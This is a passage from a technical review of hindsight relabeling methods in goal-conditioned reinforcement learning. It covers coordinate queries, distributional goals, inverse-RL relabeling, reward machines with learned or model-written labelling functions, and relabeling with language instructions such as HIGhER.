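Individual results differ widely from the averages. For the four-legged robot, blockwise queries cut GCIQL's success rate from 61% to 30% and GCIVL's from 82% to 54%. With two cubes and noisy recordings, GCIQL scored 26% with whole states and 32% with queries, but 88% with the task projection. Vélez García and colleagues warn that training on many queries at once may cause interference between them. An agent trained on queries about every joint gets less practice at the one task the benchmark measures.

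The robot-arm averages are also close partly because of the diagnostic algorithm, GCDL, which did better with queries (71%) than with the task projection (55%). Each of the other four algorithms did better with the task projection. Without GCDL, the averages are 51% with queries and 62% with the task projection, so the gap is about 11 points instead of 6.

The whole-state results deserve some caution too. To fit the experiments on a single graphics card, Vélez García and colleagues used a fifth of OGBench's training updates, with batches eight times as large. Some whole-state scores came out far below those that Park and colleagues had published for the benchmark. GCIQL is the clearest case:

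| Task (cleaner recordings) | Whole state, OGBench | Whole state, 2026 | Blockwise queries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 68 | 29 | 92 |
| Two cubes | 40 | 2 | 23 |
| Cube, drawer, window and buttons | 51 | 12 | 29 |

Queries beat the OGBench whole-state score on only one of these three tasks. Across these tasks and the four algorithms that both papers tested, whole-state goals averaged 29% in OGBench and 19% in the 2026 experiments, while queries averaged 47%. Queries therefore lead by 18 points when compared with the OGBench average, instead of 28. The four-legged robot's maze has the same problem, because more than half of the task projection's advantage over whole states comes from CRL. In the 2026 experiments, CRL scored 94% with the projection and 21% with whole-state goals, but it scored 95% with whole-state goals in OGBench.

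There is good evidence that nuisance variables hurt performance in robot-arm tasks, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the training set-up. The two papers' set-ups differ, which also makes the comparison between them imperfect. Testing queries with the full OGBench training schedule would settle much of this uncertainty.

### One model, several definitions of success

The flexibility of queries may matter more than their benchmark scores. In the cube test mentioned earlier, Vélez García and colleagues trained GCIQL on the noisy recordings of a single cube, once with whole states as goals and once with queries, and gave each model seven kinds of goal.

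| What must match | Whole state | Blockwise queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cube's position | 93 | 100 |
| Cube's yaw (its turn about the vertical axis) | 58 | 57 |
| Cube's position and yaw | 52 | 29 |
| Position of a cube in the air | 65 | 99 |
| Gripper's position | 78 | 98 |
| Gripper's position and yaw | 72 | 99 |
| Gripper's position, yaw and opening | 59 | 85 |

Whole-state goals did better than one might expect, because an agent that tries to match everything often matches the part that matters. They clearly did best when both the cube's position and yaw mattered. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may not cover such goals well or that the variables may interfere with each other.

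The order of the numbers in the state may also have contributed. A run of neighbouring numbers covers 15% to 40% of the state, so here it is at least four numbers long. The gripper's position and yaw occupy five numbers in a row, which a single run can mark exactly. The cube's yaw is the last two numbers, separated from its position by four numbers that describe the cube's full rotation. Any run that marks the yaw also marks some of those four, so the agent had hardly ever practised the query for the cube's position and yaw. This can't be the whole explanation, because no run can mark only the three numbers of the cube's position either, and that query succeeded every time.

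### What remains hand-made

Queries postpone the choice of features until someone uses the agent, which helps users whose needs change. But people still make three choices by hand.

The first is the list of coordinates. A query can only select numbers already in the state, and in OGBench a programmer chose to include the cube's position and to put its three numbers side by side. An image has no such list. Vélez García and colleagues expect that images would require learned substitutes, such as a separate set of numbers for each object. Even with a good list, matching chosen coordinates can express only some goal sets (26 of the 255 in the three-bit world), and it can't express relations such as "next to the box".

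The second is the distribution of queries during training, including how often to mark everything and how long the runs should be. Vélez García and colleagues note that an agent may not learn rare queries reliably. With 28 numbers there are about 268 million possible queries, so training can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

The third is the tolerance. In the tests above, a cube usually had to be within 4 cm of its target position and 20 degrees of its target yaw. The tolerance also has to depend on the query, because the success test averages the squared error over the numbers that count. OGBench measures positions in units of 10 cm, so a cube that is 4 cm off in one direction has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. Averaged over the cube's three coordinates, this is about 0.053, but averaged over all 28 numbers it is only 0.006. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01, the cube would fail when its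 position is the whole goal but could pass when all 28 numbers are supposed to match.

### Goals as probability distributions

In a query, each coordinate counts either fully or not at all. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a more general form in *DisCo RL*, where the goal is a probability distribution over states. The reward in state s is log p(s), so the agent seeks states that are likely under the distribution. A whole-state goal is a distribution concentrated on a single state, and a coordinate is ignored if the distribution is flat over it.

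With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a goal has two parts, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and up to a constant the reward is

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The mean plays the role of the goal state and the covariance that of the query, but the covariance can also express relations between variables. Let x be the position of an item along a line and y the position of a box. If Σ⁻¹ has 1s on its diagonal and −1s elsewhere, the reward becomes −½ ((x − y) − (μₓ − μ_y))², which depends only on the item's position relative to the box. No Gaussian has exactly this matrix, but a very elongated one comes close. A robot packing a box needs this kind of goal because the box might be anywhere.

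Relabeling replaces the mean with a state that the agent reached later in the episode, and the covariance with one drawn from the replay buffer. If the item ends up at 3 and the box at 7, a relabeled copy that uses the covariance above rewards the agent for putting the item 4 units to the left of the box, wherever the box is. The achieved state always gets the highest possible reward, so this rule serves the same purpose as the 2017 condition on m.

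Users don't have to write the matrix themselves. Nasiriany and colleagues fitted distributions to between 30 and 50 example states in which the task was complete. In one test, a robot arm had to put a red object in a box and ignore three others. In another, an agent could take an object to any of four places. They represented this either-or goal with a mixture of four Gaussians. The method often did as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

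The new method also beat HER at arranging several objects, but the comparison favored it. HER tried to reach the complete final arrangement directly, while the new method had examples of each intermediate step and moved the objects one at a time. Nasiriany and colleagues acknowledge that HER was bound to learn more slowly under these conditions.

In principle, distributions can represent every reward that depends only on the state. For a reward r(s), the designer sets p(s) proportional to e^{r(s)}, so log p(s) equals r(s) up to a constant. The 2017 reward of 0 inside the goal set and −1 outside corresponds to a distribution that is e ≈ 2.7 times as dense inside the set as outside. In practice, the agent takes the goal as an input, so the designer has to pick a family of distributions with a manageable number of parameters. Nasiriany and colleagues acknowledge that this choice determines which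 reward functions the agent can pursue. For example, a single Gaussian is always densest at its centre, so it can't represent the goal of avoiding one particular state.

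## Relabeling with reward functions instead of achieved states

Gaussian goals are still centred on a state that the agent reached. A designer can remove this requirement by writing a *task family*, a list or parametrised set of reward functions, from which the relabeler chooses. An episode can then be a good example of "be quick, but save energy", a task for which the mapping m has no value to return. Relabeling remains valid because the task doesn't change what actions do, so a program can rescore any recorded episode with any reward function in the family. The relabeler needs only a rule for choosing the function.

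### Inferring the task from the episode

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and infers which reward function would explain it. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, use this as the rule. Let ψ stand for a task, r_ψ(s, a) for its reward function and τ for an episode, meaning a sequence of states and actions. They assume that an agent pursuing ψ produces τ with probability

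p(τ | ψ) = (1/Z(ψ)) · p(s₁) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · exp(r_ψ(sₜ, aₜ)).

Here p(s₁) is the probability of the starting state, and p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) comes from the dynamics. The exponential makes an episode e ≈ 2.7 times as likely for each extra unit of reward, other things being equal. The *normaliser* Z(ψ) is the sum, over all possible episodes, of everything to the right of the fraction. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

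Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of a task given an episode, p(τ | ψ) p(ψ) / p(τ), where p(ψ) is the share of task ψ before anyone has seen the episode. The starting state, the dynamics and p(τ) are the same for every task, so they make no difference when the relabeler compares tasks. What remains is

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(Σₜ r_ψ(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z(ψ)).

The relabeler draws the new task from this distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that this choice brings the agent's data as close as relabeling can to an ideal data set, in which each task ψ appears with frequency p(ψ), together with the episodes that p(τ | ψ) makes likely. Relabeling with the formula therefore never makes the match worse, and it has no effect once the policy is optimal. Reinforcement learning brings the data closer to the same ideal by changing the episodes instead of the labels.

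Ordinary relabeling is a special case in which each task ψ is a whole-state goal and the reward is 0 if the episode ends in ψ and −∞ otherwise. Since exp(−∞) = 0, every task gets probability zero except the state where the episode ended. This is the 2017 strategy *final*, with m as the identity. Eysenbach and colleagues say this reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about", because even a near miss receives −∞.

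The 2017 condition on m doesn't determine which goal to choose when a state satisfies several, but the same formula assigns each a probability if goals have a tolerance. When the infinite penalty applies only outside the tolerance, many goals remain possible labels, each with a probability proportional to p(ψ)/Z(ψ). Z(ψ) is then the total weight of the episodes that satisfy ψ, so the relabeler favours goals that few episodes satisfy over the useless goal "any state". Given equal priors, a goal that one random episode in a hundred would satisfy is a hundred times as likely to become the label as "any state" is.

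### What the normaliser does

In a simplified example, only two episodes are possible, and they have the following total rewards on an easy task and a hard one.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, raw score | 10 | 2 |
| Episode 2, raw score | 8 | 5 |
| log Z | 10.13 | 5.05 |
| Episode 1, after subtracting log Z | −0.13 | −3.05 |
| Episode 2, after subtracting log Z | −2.13 | −0.05 |

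For the easy task, log Z is log(e¹⁰ + e⁸) ≈ 10.13, and for the hard task it is log(e² + e⁵) ≈ 5.05. Relabeling by raw scores would assign both episodes to the easy task, and the agent would get no relabeled practice at the hard one. Subtracting log Z from the scores moves episode 2 to the hard task. With equal priors, its probability of getting that label rises from 5% to 89%.

Summing over all episodes is impossible in real problems, so the algorithm estimates Z(ψ) from a random batch of data. (The printed formula for this estimate is missing a logarithm.) Replay buffers usually store single transitions, so the algorithm also replaces the total reward with a Q-value.

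The estimate compares an attempt only with others in the batch. If a skilled agent could score 50 on the hard task, episode 2 is a poor attempt at it, but it still gets the label. This does little harm in Q-learning, because the program recomputes the rewards and the network learns that the attempt earned only 5. It matters more for an agent that learns by imitation, which would copy the poor attempt. Eysenbach and colleagues tested both kinds of learning.

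### What the two methods of 2020 achieved

In six simulated goal-reaching tasks, such as moving a robot arm to a point or turning a knob with a robotic finger, relabeling by inverse reinforcement learning always learned at least as fast as relabeling with the final state, a future state or a random goal. Final-state relabeling did worse than random goals on some tasks. When the researchers made the rewards of two tasks much sparser, only inverse reinforcement learning made progress. They note that when a goal covers only part of the state, the final-state and future-state strategies need "privileged information" about which part. This information is the achieved-goal mapping, which relabeling by inverse reinforcement learning doesn't use.

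Three further experiments used families of tasks. In the first, each task was one of 32 target positions. In the second, a task was a set of weights on a walking robot's torso height, speed, foot position and effort. In the third, a task combined a target with how close the arm had to get to it. In all three, the method learned faster than random relabeling or no relabeling. For imitation, the team removed the task labels from 900 demonstrations of nine manipulation tasks. Imitating the unlabeled mixture worked no better than acting at random, but inferring the labels first gave much higher rewards.

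Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020) arrived at a similar method more simply in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*. Their relabeler draws several candidate tasks at random. For each task, it calculates the share of the agent's recent episodes that the new episode equals or beats, and it picks the task with the highest share. If several tasks tie, it prefers the one on which the episode most exceeded the value function's prediction. A version that needs less computation uses only the comparison with the value function's prediction.

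Ranking has the same purpose as the normaliser, because it prevents every episode from being relabeled with whichever task gives high rewards. Consider again the fast route and the slower one that saves energy. If a second is worth 5 joules, the fast route uses the equivalent of 100 joules and the slow one 90. At 10 joules per second, the totals are 150 and 160. Both routes have a lower total at 5 joules per second, so a relabeler that chose the best raw score would assign that rate to both episodes. Ranking assigns each route the rate at which it is the better choice, which is 5 joules per second for the slow route and 10 for the fast one. An episode in which the agent was told to hurry but took the slow route thus becomes a good example of saving energy.

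Li, Pinto and Abbeel tested the method on tasks of this kind, building the environments themselves because no benchmark for such task families existed. In one task, a simulated Fetch arm had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its energy use. The method reached higher final performance than the baselines, in some cases with a fifth as much interaction with the environment. Both 2020 methods therefore have good support on their inventors' own tasks, but these results don't show which is better.

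Neither method needs anyone to specify which goal a state achieves, but the designer still has to write a reward function that can score any episode on any task, and decide how often each task should appear. If the reward doesn't penalise an upside-down box on any task, the agent won't learn to keep boxes upright from relabeled episodes.

### Updating on every goal in a list

When the task family is a finite list, the relabeler doesn't have to choose at all. Matthews and colleagues took this approach with Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and descends through a dungeon. They turned it into a benchmark with 512 goals, each of which a program can check from what the player currently observes:

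- 264 goals concern what is next to the player, such as a tree to the left or a zombie above.
- 198 concern how many of an item the player carries. Up to nine, each number is its own goal; beyond that the list groups numbers in fives, so "10 to 14 pieces of wood" is one goal.
- The other 50 concern tools and armour, enchantments, dungeon levels and attributes such as strength.

A player standing in a field at the start of the game already satisfies at least five of these goals, because there is grass on all four sides and the player is on the top level. Each item the player picks up satisfies another. Some goals exclude each other, such as having exactly four and exactly five pieces of wood, but most do not, so there is no natural function from a state to *the* goal it achieves.

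Matthews and colleagues had to adapt HER to this situation to compare it with their method. They tried relabeling with goals drawn at random from the whole list, from those the player had just achieved, and from mixtures of the two. The best variant made two copies of each stretch of experience. It relabeled one with a goal achieved at the end of the stretch, which provides a success, and the other with a random goal, which usually provides a failure.

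Their own method, LEO (Learn Everything all at Once), changes the shape of the network. The network takes only the state, not the goal, and outputs a whole table, with a row for each goal and a column for each action. After a step from s to s′ by action a, the algorithm moves the entry for a in *every* row g toward

R(s′, g) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g),

where R(s′, g) is the reward for goal g on entering s′ and the maximum is over the next action a′. The commanded goal doesn't appear in this update. To act, the agent looks up the row for its commanded goal.

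One pass through LEO's network covers all 512 goals, so training is only 34% slower than with a single goal. Copying each transition 512 times and relabeling the copies would be 264 times slower than LEO. LEO also avoids the distortion that Plappert and colleagues described, where a lucky action seems reliable because the algorithm chose the goal after the outcome. It uses every transition to train for every goal, whether or not the agent achieved it, so luck doesn't influence which goals are selected.

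The drawback of the table is that the network has to spread its capacity over all the rows, since the agent might need any of them. LEO made progress on many hard goals but often did worse than simpler methods on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained it alongside an ordinary goal-conditioned network, a combination they call Dual LEO. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO. When trained alone, the ordinary network never learned to collect coal. In Dual LEO, the LEO network learned a clumsy way to do it early, which gave the ordinary network successes to learn from, and the ordinary network went on to become much better at it.

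HER's advantage over LEO on the smaller game with 136 goals disappeared once LEO had this partner. Dual LEO performed best on both versions of the game, narrowly on the small one and by a wide margin on the full one. These results may be explained by experiments with random subsets of the 512 goals, where the performance of PPO, which learns only about the commanded goal, fell steadily as the number of goals grew, while LEO's stayed level beyond about 150 goals.

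The comparison on the full game may put HER at a disadvantage. The team chose its relabeling strategy by testing only on the small game. HER's base algorithm, a form of Q-learning called PQN, did best when it collected experience two steps at a time. If the HER version kept that setting, its hindsight goals came from at most one step ahead, whereas the 2017 *future* strategy draws goals from the rest of the episode.

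The full benchmark is also far from solved. After a billion steps, the version of Dual LEO that averages values made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts and collected one piece of coal in 57%, but two pieces in only 23%. Its success rate was 0% for every tool made of iron or diamond.

LEO needs a list short enough to fit in the output layer of a network. Space contains infinitely many points, but a grid of them is enough if a goal counts as reached within some tolerance. In a small maze with a four-legged robot, LEO on such a grid beat all the baselines, including HER. In a larger maze it did about as well as HER. A grid would not work for goals with many dimensions, because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. LEO also treats neighbouring goals as unrelated, so it loses the generalisation across goals that Schaul and colleagues built on.

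There is no mapping from states to achieved goals here either, but the designer had to write 512 success tests and decide, for example, that having 10 pieces of wood is the same achievement as having 14. When the tests are slow to run, an agent can skip some of them. Dual LEO performed only slightly worse when each update covered a random 60% of the goals.

### Tasks with an order

In Craftax, a single observation is enough to test for a stone pickaxe because the player's inventory records what the player has made. Many tasks leave no such record, so the agent needs extra memory, which a reward machine can provide. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine by a finite set of machine states, a vocabulary of events, a rule for moving between machine states when events occur, and a rule for assigning rewards.

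One of their tasks takes place in an office drawn as a grid. A robot must fetch the mail and deliver it to an office without stepping on any of the decorations, which would break. Three events matter: reaching the mail, reaching the office and stepping on a decoration. The machine needs two working states, u₀ for "no mail yet" and u₁ for "carrying the mail":

| Event | Machine in u₀ | Machine in u₁ |
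|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches the mail | moves to u₁, reward 0 | stays in u₁, reward 0 |
| Robot reaches the office | stays in u₀, reward 0 | task ends, reward 1 |
| Robot steps on a decoration | task ends, reward 0 | task ends, reward 0 |

The policy receives the machine state together with the robot's position, so it can head for the mail in u₀ and for the office in u₁.

Toro Icarte and colleagues relabel experience by changing the machine state. After each step, the algorithm stores one copy of the step for every machine state, with the reward and next machine state that the step would have produced from that state. Suppose the robot wanders into the office before it has found the mail. The original record has a reward of 0, but the copy for u₁ has a reward of 1, because the same step would have completed the delivery if the robot had been carrying the mail. The robot therefore learns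 how to deliver mail before it has picked any up. This works because the machine state doesn't affect how the robot moves.

As with LEO, the copies don't depend on what the agent achieved. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with these copies converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof covers environments with randomness, where HER can go wrong.

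On four office tasks, Q-learning reached optimal behaviour much sooner with the copies than without them. In another test, a simulated cheetah-like robot earned a reward each time it ran to one point and back to another. With the copies, it averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training, while DDPG alone was no better than random after 30 million steps. The copies also increased training time, from 3 to 32 seconds on the four office tasks and from 3 to 23 hours on ten tasks in a world of moving balls.

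HER turns every failure into a success, but replay across machine states does not. When the cheetah had to pass five points in a row and earned its reward only at the last, none of the relabeled copies contained the reward until the robot reached that point, and the method was unreliable. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that reward machines can express tasks such as avoiding something or repeating a loop forever, which HER's goal states cannot. HER, however, can generalise to goals that the agent has never seen, and in 2020 nobody knew how to generalise to new reward machines in the same way.

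### The mapping returns as a labelling function

The machine reacts to events, which the *labelling function* L detects. L takes a step (s, a, s′) and returns the set of events from a fixed vocabulary that are true of that step. L resembles m, except that it returns a set of events rather than a single goal. A designer normally writes L by hand.

The argument about indifference also applies to L. In the simplest kind of reward machine, rewards depend only on the machine state and the labels. If L returns "reached the office" whether the mail is dry or soaked, no reward in the data depends on the difference. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and when the episode ends. This is stricter than the 2017 condition on m, which a designer could meet with the goal "any state".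 A labelling function that always returned an empty set would fail the 2026 condition for the mail task.

Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the labelling function L is always correct, an assumption they call unrealistic for many real problems. Earlier methods could learn the machine from experience, but they also relied on a correct labelling function. Learning the machine and the labelling function together was an open problem.

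### Learning or generating the labels

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to spare the designer from writing L. The most direct way is to train a network on examples. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains one on recordings in which every state has the correct labels, such as "the red box is lifted" or "the left drawer is open". With this network in place of L, the agent can compute its own rewards for any machine that uses these labels.

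In a simulation with a robot arm, two drawers and three boxes, the agent learned to pick up all three boxes in order, even though no recording involved more than one. A network that the team had trained to predict the rewards of whole tasks failed completely in this simulation. Its policy earned high rewards by the network's estimate but almost no actual reward. Learning the small pieces and combining them by rule was evidently much safer. However, the agent never succeeded with the arm without extra rewards for getting closer to each event, which it also learned from the recordings.

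People still choose the vocabulary, write the machine and supply the labels. In these experiments the labels came from a hand-written labelling function, L, although human annotators could have provided them. The results therefore show that a network can copy L well enough to train on, but not how many human labels would be needed to replace L.

A language model can also write the code. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description and a picture of a task. The model wrote the reward machine, a labelling function in Python and a short instruction for each machine state. A second model criticised the drafts, and a person could correct them. In three difficult puzzles with keys and doors, agents trained this way earned nearly the maximum reward, while all the baselines failed. In a game similar to Minecraft, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron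 and then mine a diamond.

The policy receives the instruction as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, so "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" produce similar inputs. An agent trained on two tasks could solve a third task that combined familiar steps, without further training. This partly provides the generalisation to new machines that was missing in 2020, at least within one environment.

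The designer then only has to write a description in words and perhaps check the result. But the generated code still needs a way to read facts such as "the door is open", and Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that ARM-FM relies on the environment's source code for this. ARM-FM is therefore better suited to simulators than to physical settings such as a real kitchen.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes L as a separate function. Krug and Neider object that users have to write a new one for each environment and task, and that common software has no place for it. In their machines, formulas over the observation determine when the state changes, so the robot's coordinates could trigger the move from u₀ to u₁ directly. The results match those of existing reward-machine methods. Removing L makes the machines easier to use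 with standard tools, but a person still has to write a formula that defines what reaching the mail means. Such formulas are practical only when the observation contains suitable numbers, and they would be hard to write over the pixels of a camera image.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses this open problem by treating both the reward machine and the labelling function as unknown. It assumes an environment with a finite set of states and actions, which someone has to define first.

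Parac and colleagues handle images with two kinds of pretrained model. A language model generates a vocabulary of events and the machines from the task descriptions. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then labels recorded images with the events that hold in them. One set of labeled recordings can serve many tasks, because a program can recompute the rewards for each new machine.

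Over 120 attempts at 12 tasks, the language model wrote a correct machine 114 times, and all 120 times when a person supplied the vocabulary. Labeling is harder than writing the machines, because a single false label can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Parac and colleagues therefore keep a probability for each machine state instead of choosing one. They update these probabilities using the labeler's known error rates and physical facts about the environment. For instance, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false "drawer open" label has little effect while the drawer is locked.

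On a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer and a window, this raised the success rate from 59% to 98%. It did not work well on a task that required closing both and locking them again. The vision-language model was poor at recognising a closed drawer or window, and the agent succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 97% when it trained on correct labels.

The designer does less than in the other methods but still has to describe the environment and its physical constraints, and to label some recordings without the vision-language model so that the algorithm can account for how often the model errs. Parac and colleagues trained the policies with vocabularies and machines written by experts, so they tested the automatic writing separately from the policy learning.

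## Learning the mapping when goals are sentences

Most people would rather tell a robot what to fetch than write down coordinates or a reward function. But a sentence, unlike the position of a box, is not part of the state, so the mapping m can't copy it from there.

A state also satisfies many sentences at once. A robot holding up a banana has achieved "lift a banana", "lift something yellow" and "lift a piece of fruit". If objects have four attributes and a request can mention any one or more of them, 2⁴ − 1 = 15 requests are true of each object, not counting paraphrases. Conversely, each sentence is true of many states. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) treats an instruction as a region of states, which may consist of pieces that are far apart. Its example is "red ball in front of blue cube", which infinitely many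 scenes satisfy.

### Teachers that already know the answer

The earliest solution was to have a program describe what the agent did. Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, call this program a teacher. It reads the simulator's internal variables, so its descriptions are always correct. If the agent was told "Go to the armor" but reached a blue torch, the teacher supplies "Go to the blue torch", and the algorithm stores a copy of the episode with that sentence and a reward of 1. It also stores a copy with a reward of 0 and a sentence naming something the agent did *not* reach. Since the torch may also be "the largest blue object", the method allows several teachers that each give a different true description.

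In a room with seven objects from the video game Doom, DQN succeeded in 8% of episodes without the teacher and 80% with it. On instructions that name two objects, such as "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar", success rose from 12% without the teacher to 97% with it. When the network received each instruction as an unrelated symbol instead of a string of words, it succeeded in only 24% of two-object episodes, even with relabeling. Much of the benefit therefore came from words that instructions share. Each figure comes from only two training runs, but the differences are very large.

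Whether an agent has completed a two-part instruction depends on what happened earlier in the episode, so the state must record those events. Chan and colleagues did this by adding small pictures of the objects already reached to a corner of the screen.

They also tested which descriptions are worth giving. In a grid world where the agent must reach a coloured goal square, the hindsight goals included "Reach red lava" and "Avoid any lava". With six lava squares, the agent succeeded about 80% of the time when the teacher described every outcome, and 63% when the teacher described only the desirable ones. Describing an outcome no user wants, such as reaching red lava, still helps the agent learn to reach a red square, and that skill carries over. In the Doom room, they tried "Reach no object" for episodes that ended without reaching anything, but it didn't help because, like "any state", it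 gives the agent little to learn from.

Jiang and colleagues used a more complete teacher for a simulated table with five objects that the agent can push. One function, Ω(s), returns the statements that describe state s, and another, Ψ(s, g), tests whether s satisfies goal g. After each push, the algorithm finds the statements that were false before and are true now, and stores a copy of the step for each one, marked as a success. Excluding statements that were already true avoids the worthless relabels that HER produces when the arm never touches the box. The algorithm also relabels each step with a few statements that become true later in the episode.

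The agent learned to complete about 21 instructions in an episode of 100 steps. In another test, none of the training instructions had the word "red" in their first half, but all of the test instructions did. The agent still completed about 8 test instructions per episode, compared with 0.2 for random actions.

These teachers avoid having to choose one sentence by supplying several, but each needs a program with access to all the relevant facts. Chan and colleagues note that a person could supply the sentences instead, and found that the agent learned about as well when the teacher stopped after the first 1% of training. This result is encouraging for human labeling, although no human took part in the experiment.

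### HIGhER: learning from the agent's own successes

Cideron and colleagues wanted to do without the teacher. Their method, HIGhER, relies on the fact that every success is a correctly labeled example. If the agent was told "fetch a tiny light blue ball" and the environment rewarded it, then the final state must satisfy that sentence. The method works as follows:

1. The agent pursues an instruction. If it succeeds, the algorithm adds the final state and the instruction to a data set.
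2. A network, the *mapper*, trains on this data set to produce the instruction from the final state, word by word.
3. Once the mapper is accurate enough, the algorithm also applies it to failed episodes. It stores a copy of each one with the mapper's sentence in place of the original instruction.
4. The agent trains on originals and copies together. As it improves, it succeeds more often, which gives the mapper more examples.

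The test world is a 10 × 10 grid containing ten objects, and the agent sees only the 7 × 7 patch in front of it. Objects come in five shades, five sizes, six colours and two types (key or ball), giving 300 combinations. An episode ends when the agent picks something up or after 40 steps. The instructions use a vocabulary of 27 words. Each starts with one of five openings, such as "go fetch a", and can list the adjectives for shade, size and colour in any order, so the same object can be requested in 30 ways.

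The team first tested the mapper alone, on artificially generated examples. They trained it on 240 of the combinations and held back the other 60. A sentence counted as correct only if all four attributes were right. The mapper reached about 20% accuracy with 1,000 successes and 70% with 5,000. It could also name combinations it had never seen, so it had learned something about the separate words.

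They then trained the mapper and the policy together, and began relabeling after 1,000 successes. After 5 million steps, the mapper was 78% accurate. DQN without relabeling picked the right object about 10% of the time, and DQN with a perfect scripted teacher did so 39% of the time. HIGhER came close to the scripted teacher using only the information that plain DQN had. This is a good result for the mapper, but it doesn't solve the task, since even the agent with the perfect teacher failed in most episodes.

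The policy started to improve when the mapper was only about 20% accurate. Each network's progress then aided the other's, as the contents of the replay buffer show. Excluding episodes that timed out, relabeled transitions made up about 40% of the buffer soon after relabeling began, and genuine successes made up 10%. By the end, relabeled transitions had fallen to 15% and genuine successes had risen to 60%.

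### How wrong can the sentences be?

Cideron and colleagues also measured how much labeling error the agent can tolerate. They modified the perfect teacher so that each of the four attributes had a fixed chance of being swapped for a wrong value, such as "green" for "blue". When the chance of a swap is 50%, a sentence is completely correct only 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time, yet the agent kept about 80% of the performance it reached with perfect labels. Even when the chance was 80%, it did better than DQN without relabeling.

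This is less surprising than it seems, because a wrong sentence is usually partly right. At 50% noise, two of the four attributes are correct on average, and it takes only 1.7 attributes on average to single out the target among the ten objects. (The agent doesn't know which words are wrong, though, and two objects share at least one attribute about 70% of the time.)

Random errors also tend to average out, whereas systematic errors don't. Suppose the agent picks up 100 objects of each of the six colours. The table shows how many of them get a sentence containing "blue" when half of the colour words are wrong at random, and when the mapper's only mistake is calling every purple object blue.

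| Colour of the object | Half wrong at random | Purple always called blue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 50 | 100 |
| Purple | 10 | 100 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 0 |

With random errors, "blue" is still paired with blue objects five times as often as with any other colour. The original transitions also include real failures, where the agent was told to fetch something blue and took something purple. These can easily outweigh ten false successes, but a hundred are much harder to outweigh. The consistent mapper also never outputs "purple", so relabeling provides no successes for that word. It makes far fewer mistakes (one object in six instead of one in two), but more data won't correct them.

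The result at 80% noise suggests that some of the benefit doesn't come from learning what the words mean. If wrong values are equally likely, an object's true shade and each of the four wrong shades all appear in 20% of its sentences, so the shade carries no information. The type is misleading, because the teacher calls a ball a key 80% of the time. The agent can still learn from such labels to walk up to an object and pick it up instead of running out of time. The same effect may explain part of the robustness at 50%.

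It also matters whether a wrong sentence earns a reward. The paper's abstract describes relabeled episodes as having a positive reward, but the pseudocode recomputes the reward with the environment's own function. If the reward is recomputed, a wrong sentence would just add another failure, and the noise test would measure how well the agent copes with few correct labels, not with false ones. At 80% noise, only one relabel in 625 would then be a success. This seems too few to explain the improvement, so wrong sentences probably did earn rewards in the test.

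The joint training is better evidence about realistic mistakes, because a trained network tends to repeat its errors. In one of the paper's examples, a mapper trained on 1,000 examples described a small green key as a small green ball. The final mapper was wrong 22% of the time, and the policy still performed nearly as well as the one with a perfect teacher. But the mapper kept learning throughout, so any particular confusion may not have lasted long. The experiments don't include a fixed, consistent error like the one in the table.

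### Objections to HIGhER

*ETHER* (Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) raises several objections, including that the mapper needs successes before it can help, while relabeling is most useful when successes are rare. In the grid world, the agent succeeds about 10% of the time without help, so 1,000 successes take about 10,000 episodes. If it succeeded by luck once in 10,000 episodes, they would take 10 million. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest adding human demonstrations or an exploration bonus. A teacher who describes only the earliest episodes, as in the 1% experiment, could also help until there are enough successes to train the mapper.

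Another objection is that HIGhER learns the mapping m but still needs the designer to supply the other function, the environment's success test f, which it queries about sentences the agent was never given as commands. This weakens the case for learning m here, since a program that can query f could try all 300 combinations. A program that can't query f has to reward the relabeled episode without checking the mapper's output.

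Denamganaï and colleagues tried to remove the need for f with a variant called HIGhER+. It applies the mapper to every state in the episode and gives a reward wherever the sentence matches the one for the final state, so the success test becomes [m(s) = g]. They point out that requiring an exact match isn't sound for language, because someone who picks up a blue ball has also picked up "a blue object". In HIGhER's original world, even two wordings of the same request would count as different goals. On a similar pickup task, HIGhER+ raised the success rate after 200,000 steps from 13% to 16%. A further variant, which also trained the mapper to treat states just before a success as achieving nothing, scored between 14% and 16%. These differences are weak evidence because each method had only three runs.

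The mapper also returns only one sentence for each state, because it picks the most likely word at each step. If it always outputs "banana", then "something yellow" never becomes a hindsight goal. Sampling words from its predicted probabilities would help, but still wouldn't favour informative goals the way Eysenbach and colleagues' normaliser does. Because early successes are mostly luck, the mapper would learn to output each true sentence about as often as users command it, however vague it is.

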